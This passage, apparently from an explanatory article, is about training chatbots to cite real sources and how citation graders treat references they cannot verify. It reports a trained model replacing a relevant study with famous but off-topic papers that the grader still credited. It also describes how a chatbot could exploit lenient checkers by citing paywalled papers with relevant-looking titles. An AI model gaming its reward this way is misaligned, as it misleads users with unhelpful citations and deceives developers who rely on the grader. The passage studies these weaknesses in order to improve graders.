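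The trained model also cited famous sources more often. Mentions of the *New England Journal of Medicine* rose from 68 to 89. This often helped, because the model is more likely to recall landmark papers correctly. On a question about how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, however, it replaced a relevant study with better-known papers on anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia. The grader gives the new papers full credit because they exist, although they don't answer the question.

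Goyal calls the look-up "unspoofable", and the program accepted no fakes in a test of 47 references. But it rejected only 12, so the sample contained at most 12 fakes, and the true rate of accepting fakes could be as high as about 25%. Naboulsi's experience with database matches is another reason for caution. The program also rejected about 7.7% of real references, including some conference papers and preprints.

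### Scoring "could not verify"

The reward function has to score every citation, including those the grader can't verify. Penalizing unverified citations as heavily as fake ones would discourage real citations, but if there is no penalty, a chatbot can learn to cite sources that are hard to access.

Existing graders differ in how they treat sources they can't confirm. *PseudoBench* (2026) tells its checker to treat a reference as genuine when the evidence is inconclusive, but with lower confidence. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) adds a middle verdict, "potential", between real and hallucinated. Fan and colleagues don't count a claim as a hallucination if a technical fault blocks the source, but they do if the grader searches for the source and can't find it. One checking prompt in *DR Tulu* is more lenient. When only a source's title is available, the prompt counts the source as support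 if the title looks relevant. A chatbot could exploit this by citing paywalled papers with relevant-looking titles.

The right penalty depends on what share of unverified citations are fake, and Naboulsi's re-run suggests that this can vary a lot even within one study. Among the unverified citations, the second attempt found 29 fabricated and 2 real in the first stretch, and 14 of each in the next. A developer would therefore have to keep checking a sample by hand during training and adjust the penalty.

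Better checkers would leave fewer citations unverified. *Veri-R1* (2025) trains a checker that can answer "not enough info". The checker earns full credit for judging a claim supported or refuted only if it also finds all the evidence labeled as necessary by human annotators or in the dataset, so a lucky guess earns less.
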